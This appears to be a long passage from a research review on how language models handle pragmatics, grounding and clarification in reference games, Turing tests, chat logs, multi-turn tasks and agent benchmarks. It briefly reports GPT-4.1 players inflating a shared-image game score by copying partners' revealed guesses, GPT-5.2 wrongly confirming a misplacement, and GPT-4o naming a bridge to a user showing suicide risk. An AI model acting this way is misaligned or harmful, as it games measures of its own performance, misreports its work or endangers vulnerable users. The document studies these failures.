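The five models in the benchmark date from 2024, and later studies have mostly tested related skills. *Do Large Language Models Understand Double Mismatches?* (2026) looked at Persian sentences that use a plural pronoun for one person to show respect. In everyday speech, people can break the usual agreement with that pronoun to add intimacy. GPT-4 produced the respectful form but not the intimate one. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), people rated replies to 1,623 prompts about Arabic culture, giving Gemini an average of 3.84 out of 5 and GPT-5 an average of 3.55. They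 marked both models down for a secular or Western framing far more often than for factual errors.

### When models write better than they judge

In DRInQ, GPT-4o wrote plausible scenes for indirect questions but often misread such scenes when it had to choose an interpretation. This seems to contradict the idea that judging is easier, but both the writing and the judging were different kinds of task. When writing, GPT-4o started from a meaning and could choose any details that fitted it, whereas a model that replies to a user has to deal with whatever the user has said. When judging, a model in DRInQ had to work out the speaker's meaning, while the false-presupposition judges only had to recognize whether a reply rejected an assumption that the prompt had already identified.

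Model judges can also fail to recognize apt replies. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that models responding in Persian often refused harmful requests indirectly, by explaining first or offering a lawful alternative, which may suit a culture where a flat refusal can seem rude. The model that judged these replies overlooked refusals unless they came at the beginning.

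## Experiments with live conversation partners

A person who gets a badly chosen reply during a task can ask what it means, try other words or give up, while someone reading it in a questionnaire can only give it a low mark. Several groups of researchers have therefore paired people with language models on tasks that neither partner can finish alone, and recorded how well each pair did.

### How a reference game works

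In a reference game, one partner, the director, describes items, and the other, the matcher, picks them out. The items usually have no obvious name. Many experimenters use tangrams, abstract figures built from a few geometric shapes. The partners go through the same items several times, and the experimenters record how often the matcher is right, how many words the partners use, and how much wording each description shares with the previous one for the same item.

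Pairs of people improve on all three measures. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the first description, "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur", shrinks to "the dinosaur". Psychologists call such a label a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between particular partners about how to see an item. The short label works because of the partners' common ground, and a newcomer might not know which figure they meant.

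Wang and colleagues also analysed an existing collection of tangram games between 42 pairs of people. The pairs took 3.9 turns per correct choice over their first 20 items and 2.6 over the whole session. Near the end, they used about 30% as many content words per item as at the start.

### People and GPT-5 describing tangrams

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of GPT-5 copies and mixed pairs. Each pair went through ten tangrams five times, swapping roles after every item. The matcher chose a figure, and then both partners saw which one the director had meant. The 109 students did not know whether their partner was a person. GPT-5 ran with low reasoning effort.

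The researchers measured the overlap between two descriptions as

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A and B are the sets of words in each. "The leaping dancer" and "leaping dancer" share two of three words, so their overlap is 0.67.

| First round to last | Correct choices | Words per description | Overlap with previous description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.23 to 0.43 |
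| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | About twice the people's by the end |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | About 30 at the end | 0.23 to 0.30 |

The mixed pairs and the GPT-5 pairs started at nearly the same level, so GPT-5's first descriptions were no clearer to another copy of GPT-5 than to a person. The GPT-5 pairs improved until they communicated almost perfectly, though their descriptions got no shorter. The mixed pairs improved much less.

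People mostly described the figures with analogies, such as "the ice skater". Analogies made up 68% of the descriptions in human pairs and 5% in GPT-5 pairs. GPT-5's descriptions tended to consist at least partly of lists of shapes and angles. In the mixed pairs, people often proposed a short label that GPT-5 then didn't adopt. Directors generally kept closer to their pair's earlier wording if it had worked, but GPT-5 did not when its matcher was a person. People wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to each other.

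In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them as the game went on. Messages in the mixed pairs became about as short as those between people, and accuracy rose slightly. But these pairs still made clearly more errors and had less overlap between their descriptions from round to round than human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions did very well with short labels. That comparison is a little unfair to the mixed pairs, because the researchers had refined the instructions by testing them on pairs of GPT-5 copies. Instructions refined in games with people might have narrowed the gap further.

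### All four combinations of roles

Because the partners in that study kept swapping roles, it is hard to tell whether GPT-5 was worse at describing or at matching. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the roles fixed and tested every combination of human and model. In each of four rounds, the director helped the matcher put 12 pictures of baskets in the right order, and both could type as much as they liked. The model was GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off, which kept its replies quick.

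| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in first round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | Rose above 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | Fell to 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | Fell by about 15 points a round |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | No clear change |

The human pairs developed labels such as "scary rodent", and one pair referred to a basket as "the one we worked hard on last time". GPT-5.2 never developed this kind of shorthand with its partners. As a matcher, it tended to repeat the whole description and ask for confirmation, even when only one basket could fit. When one person described a rabbit basket by its red eyes, GPT-5.2 asked whether the rabbit had little feet. The person mentioned the feet in later rounds and by the last round called it just the front-facing rabbit with feet, but GPT-5.2 brought up the red eyes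 again.

As a director, GPT-5.2 made more serious mistakes. In the first two rounds, one matcher questioned it about the band around a basket to distinguish that basket from a similar one, and chose correctly both times. In the third round, GPT-5.2 described a basket shaped like a cat's head instead. In the fourth, it described a basket that the matcher had already placed, and when the matcher pointed this out, it replied that the placement was correct. GPT-5.2 had lost track of which basket came next, so a shorter label would not have helped.

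Matchers noticed the difference. They rated whether working together had improved over time on a five-point scale, giving human directors an average of 4.9 and GPT-5.2 an average of 2.1.

Some of the decline may come from how Zeng and colleagues set up the model. In a few extra games between two copies of GPT-5.2, they turned reasoning on at three levels, and final accuracy was 92%, 92% and 100%, compared with 77% without reasoning. They stress that accuracy didn't rise steadily, but these games started with at least 11 of the 12 baskets right, which left hardly any room to improve. With no more than two games at each level, the results can't show that reasoning solves the problem, but they make it risky to blame the decline on an inability to build common ground.

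GPT-5.2 also had a poorer memory than its human partners. It kept the text of earlier rounds but not the pictures, so it could not check which basket an earlier phrase had referred to.

### Why model pairs improved in one study and declined in the other

Members of both teams ran a joint follow-up, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), in which copies of GPT-5.2 or the newer GPT-5.5 played 40 basket games with each other. This time the models kept the pictures from earlier rounds, with right and wrong placements marked. Half of the games used a prompt like the one in the first basket study, which told the director to "be concise but informative". The other half used a blunter prompt, adapted from the second tangram experiment, that called for descriptions as short as possible and only one or two words in later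 rounds.

With the general prompt, GPT-5.5 pairs used 710 words a round, or about 59 per basket, and GPT-5.2 pairs used 1,251. The blunt prompt cut these totals by 76% for GPT-5.5 and 63% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.5 pairs settled on labels such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye" and still placed 97.5% of the baskets correctly in the last round, compared with 92.5% for GPT-5.2 pairs. A few games went worse because a label such as "dark round basket" fitted more than one basket.

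The researchers conclude that the style of prompt explains why the earlier studies disagreed, but it explains only when models shorten their descriptions. The earlier studies hardly disagreed about that, since GPT-5 didn't shorten its descriptions in the first tangram experiment either. They disagreed mainly about accuracy, which rose between copies of GPT-5 and fell between copies of GPT-5.2. In the follow-up, accuracy was high with both prompts, so the prompt can't explain the earlier drop. The missing pictures are a more likely cause, though the follow-up also changed other parts of the software.

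The finding about length is still informative because "Be concise but informative" is close to Grice's maxim of Quantity, which people follow in these games without being told to. Typing takes them time, and they can see that their partner already knows the basket. A model saves nothing by writing less. However, the general prompt also made the director list each basket's distinguishing features before writing a message, which may have encouraged long descriptions. Nobody has yet changed only the instruction about length. Developers can also train models to be brief in such games.

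### Whether two copies of a model build common ground

Two copies of a model may use the same words because they have agreed on them, or because they are the same model. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues had 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies play a version of the tangram game, then created artificial pairs from the records. Each artificial pair combined turns by players from two different games, about the same figure and at a similar stage. Both players had described the figure before, but not to each other.

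The odds that a turn contained a shared expression were about seven times as high in real human pairs as in artificial human pairs. For GPT-5, about 98% of turns contained one in both real and artificial pairs, so overlapping words are not evidence that two copies have agreed on anything.

They aren't evidence against it either. GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's, so almost any two would have shared some expression. Strangers already scored 98%, which left little room for partners to score higher.

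The rise in accuracy that Jones and colleagues found is better evidence that the copies learned from their shared history. The copies got only 56% right in the first round, so being the same model was not enough for them to understand each other from the start. They may have learned what their partner's descriptions referred to, or just become better at telling the figures apart. Swapping partners before the last round could show which. Human pairs should do worse after a swap, because "the dinosaur" may mean nothing to the new partner. If GPT-5 stayed at 99%, it would not have needed an agreement with a particular partner.

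A good score can also be misleading. *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which each player sees three photographs and must find out which ones their partner also has. The maximum score over three rounds is 18, and random guessing would give about 9.

| | Score out of 18 | Words per game | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.6 | 338 | 74 |
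| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 |

GPT-4.1 comes fairly close to people, partly because its players copy their partners' guesses. They often revealed their guesses during the conversation, and the partner then gave the same ones. This helps when the right answers happen to be identical for both players, as they were in 56 of the 150 rounds the models played. GPT-4.1 pairs scored 1.1 points more out of 6 in those rounds than in others, whereas people scored less than 0.1 more. After Imai and colleagues told GPT-4.1 not to reveal its guesses, its advantage in those rounds fell to 0.26 points.

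### Whether people and models see different things

Mixed pairs may struggle because a person and a model notice different things in the same picture. Jones and colleagues argue along these lines that partners need similar ways of interpreting a figure before they can agree on what to call it. This could explain why short analogies didn't solve the mixed pairs' difficulties. GPT-5 might call a figure a "leaping dancer" when its partner sees a man falling over.

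Some other results support the same conclusion. Zeng and colleagues cite an experiment by Tan and colleagues in which models and people tended to make errors on different tangram items. In the first basket study, GPT-5.2 and another company's model, Claude Opus 4.5, got only 25% or 33% of the baskets right at the start, depending on which was director, compared with 92% for two copies of GPT-5.2. But each figure comes from only one or two games, and a model that reads pictures poorly would have produced the same result.

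Differences in perception can't explain everything, though. In the tangram game, both partners saw the right answer after every choice, so a matcher could remember which figure its partner called "the dancer" without seeing a dancer in it. GPT-5 learned descriptions from copies of itself this way within a few rounds, yet in the first experiment it often ignored the labels people offered. In a puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, which the follow-up describes, people likewise adopted GPT-4.1's expressions more readily than GPT-4.1 adopted theirs.

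The basket study provides the clearest evidence against this explanation. In the first round, people understood GPT-5.2's descriptions at least as well as other people's, getting 85% of the baskets right, compared with 80% in human pairs. Their accuracy fell only later. If the partners had seen the baskets too differently, the problems would have begun in the first round. They did begin then when a person was the director and GPT-5.2 was the matcher, so a difference in perception may well have contributed to the result for those pairs.

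Researchers could measure this difference directly by taking the final labels from games between people and giving them, without any conversation, to GPT-5 and to new human players. If GPT-5 identified far fewer figures than the new players, it would probably be seeing the figures differently than people do.

### A speaker whose omissions mislead

Build What I Mean, a test from *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026), avoids this complication by using no pictures. A model follows written instructions for stacking coloured blocks and answers with a list of colours and coordinates. Some instructions leave out a colour or a number. For example, after "Stack three green blocks", the speaker may say "Build a yellow stack to the right of the green one". The natural inference is that the yellow stack should also be three blocks high.

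The model works with two speakers in turn, each of whom gives 12 incomplete instructions and eight complete ones. Pragmatic Pia leaves something out only when this inference gives the right answer, but the inference is right for only four of Literal Lisa's incomplete instructions. After every structure, the model learns what the speaker wanted.

A correct structure earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 10. The model may ask one question per instruction, for 5 points, and gets a reliable answer. If p is the probability that its guess is right, guessing earns on average

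10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

while asking earns 10 − 5 = 5, provided that the model then builds correctly. Asking is therefore worthwhile when p is below 0.75. A builder should trust its inferences about Pia's instructions and question Lisa:

| Strategy for incomplete instructions | Points with Pia | Points with Lisa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 120 | −40 | 80 |
| Always ask | 60 | 60 | 120 |
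| Ask only Lisa | 120 | 60 | 180 |

No builder can know at the start which speaker is reliable, so 180 is an ideal. But each answer shows whether the obvious guess would have been right, so even a builder who asks every time can soon tell the speakers apart. The models' average number of questions was as follows:

| | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
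| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close to the best strategy. GPT-5.1 almost never asked about omissions, and Gemini asked about nearly all of them. Claude asked Lisa slightly more often, but a difference of one question means little with only four games per model. Gemini still got about one structure in seven wrong, so some of its errors must have had a cause other than failing to ask.

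The models did respond to differences between the speakers. In a separate experiment with the same kinds of instruction, they couldn't ask questions but rated their confidence from 1 to 4. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's ratings were 0.6 points lower for Lisa than for Pia, Gemini's about 0.3 lower and Claude's 0.1 lower. GPT-5.1's confidence therefore depended most on the speaker, yet it asked almost no questions when asking carried a penalty. In a pilot without that penalty, models asked about nearly every omission, so they can recognize missing information. They failed to weigh the penalty for asking against what they had learned about the speaker.

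Afterwards, the models commented on the two speakers. Bila and colleagues say the models wrongly blamed Lisa for leaving out more information than Pia did. That is not quite fair to Claude, which wrote that Lisa "sometimes assumed I would infer colors or stack heights from context". This description is close to the truth, but Claude's ratings and questions hardly reflected it.

For comparison, Bila and colleagues use an earlier study in which people followed the same kind of instructions. The 40 participants who asked at least one question, half of the total, asked questions about 37% of Lisa's instructions and 28% of Pia's, or roughly 7.4 questions each for Lisa and 5.5 for Pia. They distinguished between the speakers more than any of the models did, but they also often asked Pia unnecessary questions.

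The incentives were very different, however, because people got no reply to their questions and neither lost nor gained points by asking. The half who asked showed that they noticed Lisa's unreliability, but not that they would have used points wisely. The other half asked nothing, much like GPT-5.1. A fair comparison would give people the same replies and deduct the same points for asking.

### Passing for a person

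Models have done much better in some other live conversations. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges chat with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes and then decide which was the person. When a prompt told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Llama 3.1 with the same prompt reached 56%, which was not clearly different from an even split. GPT-4o, included as a baseline, reached 21%, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, reached 23%.

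*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model has also passed the test in Finnish, with participants in Finland. It notes that all earlier passes were in English, with participants in the United States, and depended on an elaborate prompt. Another version of the test, by Temtsin and colleagues, had produced different results.

To pass a Turing test, a model has to follow a casual conversation for a few minutes, strike the right tone and keep up a believable character. This takes some pragmatic skill, since a reply that ignored an obvious hint could give the model away. But the model and the judge don't have to complete a task together, so if the model misunderstands a remark, it can change the subject or make a joke, as people do.

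The tangram experiment measured how well pairs played the game and whether GPT-5's partners believed it was a person, using the same conversations. When GPT-5 was instructed to be brief and use analogies, 59% of its partners believed it was a person, up from 12% without those instructions. Real people convinced 84% of their partners. But pairs that included the instructed GPT-5 did much worse at the game than human pairs. Zeng and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 fails the Turing test because it fails to build common ground, and their participants did recognize it easily. The tangram result suggests that whether people notice a model that fails at this depends on the prompt, because many didn't identify GPT-5 as a machine even when they did poorly at the game with it.

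### Changing someone's mind

Persuasion is a harder test than small talk because the listener may resist. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, debaters from world championships and the winners of an online persuasion contest. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than these experts, even when the experts chose their own topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. In the last experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as canvassers from a fundraising firm did.

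A persuader has to know a good deal about the topic, present it clearly and respond to what the listener says. According to the study, the AI's advantage came mainly from how much information it could supply in a short time. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length. Long, detailed messages made GPT-5.2 a tiresome partner in the basket game, but they help in persuasion. A misunderstanding also does less harm in persuasion, because a listener who misses one argument may still be convinced by the next, while a matcher who misreads one phrase picks the wrong basket.

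## What records of everyday use show

In the experiments with baskets and coloured blocks, the researchers chose the task and knew the right answer. In everyday use, people bring their own goals to chatbots, and some of their conversations are logged. Researchers can use these logs to study how people word requests outside a test and how often they have to correct the reply.

A log doesn't record what the user meant, though. Someone who asks for a story and leaves after one reply may have got what they wanted or may have given up. Researchers also can't control who asks what, so a difference between two logs may come from the users, their tasks or the assistants. Simulations and audits give researchers some control, but neither involves a user who needs the answer. In a simulation, a program plays the user and the right answer is known. In an audit, researchers send the same prepared messages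 to several systems.

### Who does the repair work

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied grounding in logs from Bing Chat and from WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI models in exchange for their data. For comparison, they used MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which one person plays the assistant for another. They sorted what each side did into three groups:

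1. Advancing acts build on what the other side has said, for example by acknowledging it or asking a follow-up question.
2. Disambiguating acts guard against a possible misunderstanding. An assistant may ask what the user meant, or "overrespond" by supplying more than the user asked for.
3. Addressing acts deal with a misunderstanding that has already happened. A user may correct the assistant, put the request in other words, or start again in a new conversation.

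GPT-4o mini did the labelling, and it agreed reasonably well with people on a sample of 30 conversations.

| Share of turns | Chatbot users | Chatbots | Users of a human assistant | Human assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for or giving clarification | 6% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Overresponding | 0% | 45% | – | 5% |

According to the paper's abstract, models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification. But this compares chatbots with their own users, so it doesn't show that a person in the chatbot's place would have asked more. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns, though the requests they handled may have needed fewer questions.

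The other differences are harder to dismiss. Chatbot users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots did, while people working with a human assistant asked 1.7 times as many as the assistant did. Chatbots also overresponded nine times as often as human assistants. A long reply can cover several readings of a request, but the user then has to find the part that applies.

Users then had to do much of the repair. Rewordings and corrections made up 5% and 18% of their turns with chatbots, compared with 4% and 3% with human assistants. (The first pair may be the wrong way round, since Shaikh and colleagues also say that restarts, at 10.7% of WildChat sessions, were more common than corrections.)

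Early trouble predicted more trouble. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn addressed a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% right after another such turn. In Bing Chat it rose from 8% to 32%. Shaikh and colleagues describe the failures as compounding, but the same pattern could appear without one failure causing the next. Suppose the chance is always 5% in four conversations out of five, and always 40% in the fifth because the request is hard. The rate at the start would be

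0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.12

and the rate after one failure would be

(0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.40²) / 0.12 ≈ 0.28

That is nearly the rise in WildChat, although no failure in this example makes another more likely.

Shaikh and colleagues also turned 1,740 opening messages from WildChat into a test called RIFTS. They used a small model trained on the logs to predict how each user would continue, and kept only messages where the prediction was confident and correct. The test requires a clarifying question if the user was likely to correct or clarify something, a follow-up question if the user was likely to build on the reply, and neither for the remaining messages. Seven models, the newest being o3-mini from early 2025, scored 23% on average. They responded as required to 96% of the messages that needed no question, but to only 2% of the others.

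The 2% is low partly because the test accepts only a question. In one message that the test treats as needing clarification, the user asks what causes tailbone pain. A list of common causes is a reasonable reply to a stranger, though a doctor would want to know more. Accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B rose to 54% when a predictor of the same kind specified which type of question to ask. This shows that the model can ask when told to, but it is little evidence that the model can work out when to ask, because the predictor had made that decision.

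### One instruction over several messages

Logs can't show what would have happened if a user had explained everything at the start. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) simulated users who did this and users who didn't. They took 600 instructions for six kinds of task from existing tests and split each into fragments. The first fragment gives the general aim, and each of the others adds one detail.

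In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out when he will have 60. The split version opens by asking only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. GPT-4o mini simulated the user and revealed at most one fragment of the problem per turn. A model given only the hourly rate and the target of 60 may answer "three hours". When the user then reveals that eight an hour melt, the model has to change its answer to five hours.

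Fifteen models went through each instruction ten times in each format. The table gives average scores for four of them, with the whole instruction at once and then in fragments:

| | Python code | Database queries | Commands to other software | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97 → 73 | 93 → 46 | 95 → 63 | 92 → 71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 → 68 | 97 → 44 | 98 → 36 | 90 → 64 |
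| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78 → 66 | 94 → 35 | 95 → 33 | 85 → 70 |
| o3 | 86 → 53 | 92 → 35 | 90 → 60 | 82 → 63 |

Scores fell by an average of 39% across all models and tasks. The paper's introduction gives a smaller fall, from 90% to 65%, but the full results match the 39% figure. When Laban and colleagues put all the fragments into one message as a list, the models kept 95% of their original scores, so the splitting had removed little information.

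They also measured how much the ten runs of an instruction differed. If S is the set of scores from those runs, then

aptitude = 90th percentile of S

unreliability = 90th percentile of S − 10th percentile of S

Aptitude fell by only 16%, while unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could often still do the task, but their success varied from one run to the next. If they had always failed the same third of the instructions, their unreliability on right-or-wrong tasks would have been zero.

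Laban and colleagues found that models tended to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions and then hold on to their first attempt. A further test on four of the tasks supports this. After sending the last fragment, the user restated everything in one message. GPT-4o's score rose from 59% to 77%, still below the 91% it scored when given the same list without the earlier conversation. Since the restatement included every detail, something in the earlier conversation must have lowered the score.

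One possible cause is the models' own replies. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, replayed nearly 3,000 such conversations with every earlier reply replaced by the word "Acknowledged". The average score rose by only 2.7 points out of 100. Among conversations with a right-or-wrong result, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these reversals were probably due to chance, because related edits did not always have the same effect when Li and colleagues repeated them. Replacing the replies helped with commands to other software but hurt with code, where an earlier draft may be worth keeping.

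Newer models lose less, but they still lose. Li and colleagues measured the fall in points:

| | Points lost (of 100) when the instruction came in fragments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

Laban's team has also retested models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the fall shrank from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the 33% is relative to the single-message list, whereas the 39% was relative to the original instruction. Measured against the list, the older models' fall would have been about 36%.

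These simulations compare a model with itself, so they don't show how well a person would cope with the same fragments. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) points out that such designs also hold the user constant, so they can't show what people do when a model goes wrong. A real user who reads "three hours" might object at once that the snowballs melt. Laban expects losses to be larger with real users, because people also change their minds. Losses could be larger or smaller than in the simulations, probably depending on how easily the user can spot a wrong answer.

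*ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a medical test that uses real patients' questions, offers a partial check on the simulations. GPT-5's average score from an automatic judge fell from 75 on the first question to 59 on later ones, and Claude Haiku's fell from 72 to 47 by the third. Unlike the simulations, this test asked different questions at later turns, and those may have been harder.

### Indirect signs of distress

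A user can also give a sign of trouble without asking for help. In an audit by Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, a person says they have just lost their job and asks which bridges in New York City are taller than 25 metres. A listener who connects the two sentences will suspect that the person is thinking about suicide, and will ask about that instead of answering the literal question.

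Like the unstated condition in the car wash question, this may not be an implicature, because the person may not want the listener to notice.

A psychiatrist on the team wrote ten messages of this kind, two for each of five symptoms. The researchers gave the models a summary of clinical guidelines and sometimes put the message into a real therapy transcript. They used GPT-4o to rate each reply on a narrow question, such as whether the reply gave examples of bridges, and its ratings agreed closely with human ratings.

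Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models did so less than 80% of the time, and five commercial therapy chatbots about 50%, though each chatbot answered only ten messages. The models did better with suicidal thoughts (around 80%) than with delusions, where GPT-4o and the largest Llama model responded appropriately about 45% of the time.

One of GPT-4o's replies to the bridge question expressed sympathy, suggested contacting a mental health professional and then named a bridge. The model had evidently detected the distress, so its mistake was naming a bridge anyway. A smaller model that named no bridges might not have detected the distress at all.

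Moore and colleagues didn't pair these messages with similar ones from people who were not at risk. As with the car wash question, a chatbot could therefore pass by always giving the cautious answer, even to an engineering student. A good assistant should lean towards asking whether someone is all right, because asking needlessly does far less harm than missing a crisis, but the audit can't show how often a model asks people who are not at risk.

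The models in this audit date from April 2025 or earlier, and developers have since made changes. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to agree less readily with users, a habit that Moore and colleagues suspect led to the poor replies to delusions. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on OpenAI's own test results, rates GPT-5's thinking mode as very good on self-harm. But a model can do well on messages that mention self-harm outright and still miss a hint. Progress is also hard to follow through a developer's own reports. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* says scores from different reports are generally not comparable because the policies, graders and test data change. Outside testers could learn more by sending the ten messages to current models, along with harmless versions of each.

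### Agents with incomplete instructions

When a chatbot guesses wrong, the user can correct its reply, but an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps with tools, may build a whole program on a wrong guess before anyone sees it. For example, if a user asks for a program that ranks runners by time but doesn't say how to handle ties, the agent can ask, or it can pick a rule and carry on.

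According to *CONTRA* (2026), coding agents that decide whether to ask questions often fail to ask necessary ones. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, has the model write several programs and asks a question if they behave differently, but it asks many unnecessary questions. CONTRA's method first checks that the instructions leave a question open, then writes programs for the possible answers and asks only if the programs behave differently. For example, if the instructions didn't say how to handle ties, the agent would ask only if the tie rule changed the output. Of the methods compared, this one struck the best balance between missed and needless questions with agents built on GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and two other models.

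How often a model asks questions is a poor measure by itself, as it was in Build What I Mean. An agent from *CLEAT* (2026), trained to ask when a question is worth asking, did so for 85.6% of vague instructions. When the test also included instructions that needed no question, the agent was right about whether to ask 84% of the time. Other methods that asked at similar rates differed a good deal in how often they made the right decision.

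Some tests include an instruction to ask questions, so they can't show whether the agent would ask unprompted. *ClarEval* (2026) takes clear coding tasks, makes them ambiguous, and instructs the agent not to guess. *SWE-Clar* (2026) requires the agent to interview a simulated client who knows the full requirements before it builds the software.

SWE-Clar usefully scores the agent's answers to questions about what the client wants separately from the software, which is checked with acceptance tests. An agent that gives the wrong tie rule in its answers has misunderstood the client or failed to ask. If it states the rule correctly but the software breaks it, misunderstanding is ruled out, and the agent may have made a programming mistake, lost track of the rule, or disregarded it. A single score for the finished software would not distinguish between these causes.

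The same problem affects tests of longer exchanges with agents. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, but its score fell from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on the second follow-up. GPT-OSS had a similar fall, partly for a reason unrelated to understanding the conversation: in 56% of its dialogues, it wrote its answer as ordinary text without using the command that closes a task. The scoring may also explain some of the falls, because the automatic judge had no access to the evidence from earlier requests and could not always tell where an agent got its information.

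Logs of ordinary chats could also help to distinguish misunderstood requests from disregarded instructions. Shaikh and colleagues give "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python" as an example of a repair. The model guessed wrong if the user's first message didn't name a language, but it failed to follow an instruction if that message asked for JavaScript. Their figures count both as repairs, though a clarifying question would have helped only in the first case.

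## What training and longer reasoning change

Comparing two commercial models seldom reveals why one understands a remark better. Researchers get closer to the cause by changing one thing in a model and keeping the rest the same. For example, they can ask the same questions before and after a stage of training, or with the thinking mode off and on. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference is due to that change.

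An intervention can improve a model's performance even if the lack of that intervention didn't cause the original failure. A stage of training also changes how a model writes as well as what it understands, so better results may not show which of the two was at fault.

### From pretraining to preference training

*The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested open models after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after direct preference optimization to see when pragmatic ability appears. Each item in its test set, AltPrag, presents two replies that convey the same fact in different ways. For example, when one colleague asks another on a Friday, "Are you going to the gym?", the other might say "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain what the speaker intends by each reply and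 why someone might choose it over the other. GPT-4.1 compares the explanation with a reference that GPT-4o wrote and three people approved.

Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged about 6 out of 10, and models generally scored 8 or more after preference training. The judge also compared explanations from successive stages of the same model:

| | Instruction-tuned preferred to base | Preference-trained preferred to instruction-tuned |
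|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 73% | 80% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 72% | 77% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 43% | 92% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 74% | 68% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 61% | 90% |

Understanding may have improved less than these gains suggest. Preference training teaches a model to write answers that raters like, and GPT-4.1 may have rewarded clear writing as well as insight. Two human annotators mostly agreed with GPT-4.1 on a sample, but that doesn't rule out the problem, because people also like clear writing.

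A yes-or-no test depends less on a model's writing ability. When Yu and colleagues repeated the implicature test by Ruis and colleagues, the base version of OLMo-2-32B got 75.5% right, compared with 57.7% for the much larger GPT-3 in the original study. Base models can resolve many implicatures before any instruction tuning, although the newer models' web training data may have included some of the questions.

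More pretraining text may also help. Qwen3-1.7B, pretrained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 6.5 on AltPrag. OLMo-2-7B, which has four times the parameters but was pretrained on only 4 trillion tokens, scored 6.1. The two families differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a test of one model at two stages of training.

Preference training may make models worse at some parts of conversation. In 2024, Shaikh and colleagues reported that it reduced grounding, which includes checking that one has understood a remark, in the models of that time. This is compatible with the results on AltPrag, because explaining a remark is a different skill.

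### The same model with thinking off and on

Comparing the same model with its thinking mode on and off is a cleaner experiment, because the parameters stay the same. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to study scalar implicature. In a typical question, a speaker says "Some teenagers criticize Guy", and the model is asked whether the speaker believes that not all teenagers do. Answering "yes" reflects the pragmatic reading, and "no" the literal one. Other questions test "or", which often suggests "not both", and graded words such as "good", which may suggest "not excellent".

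If R is the share of answers that take the pragmatic reading, the effect of thinking is

ΔR = R(thinking) − R(no thinking)

For models with no setting to turn reasoning off, the researchers either forced an empty reasoning block or compared the lowest reasoning setting with the highest. The table gives the change in percentage points, which for indirect answers like "I wore gloves" is the change in accuracy. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

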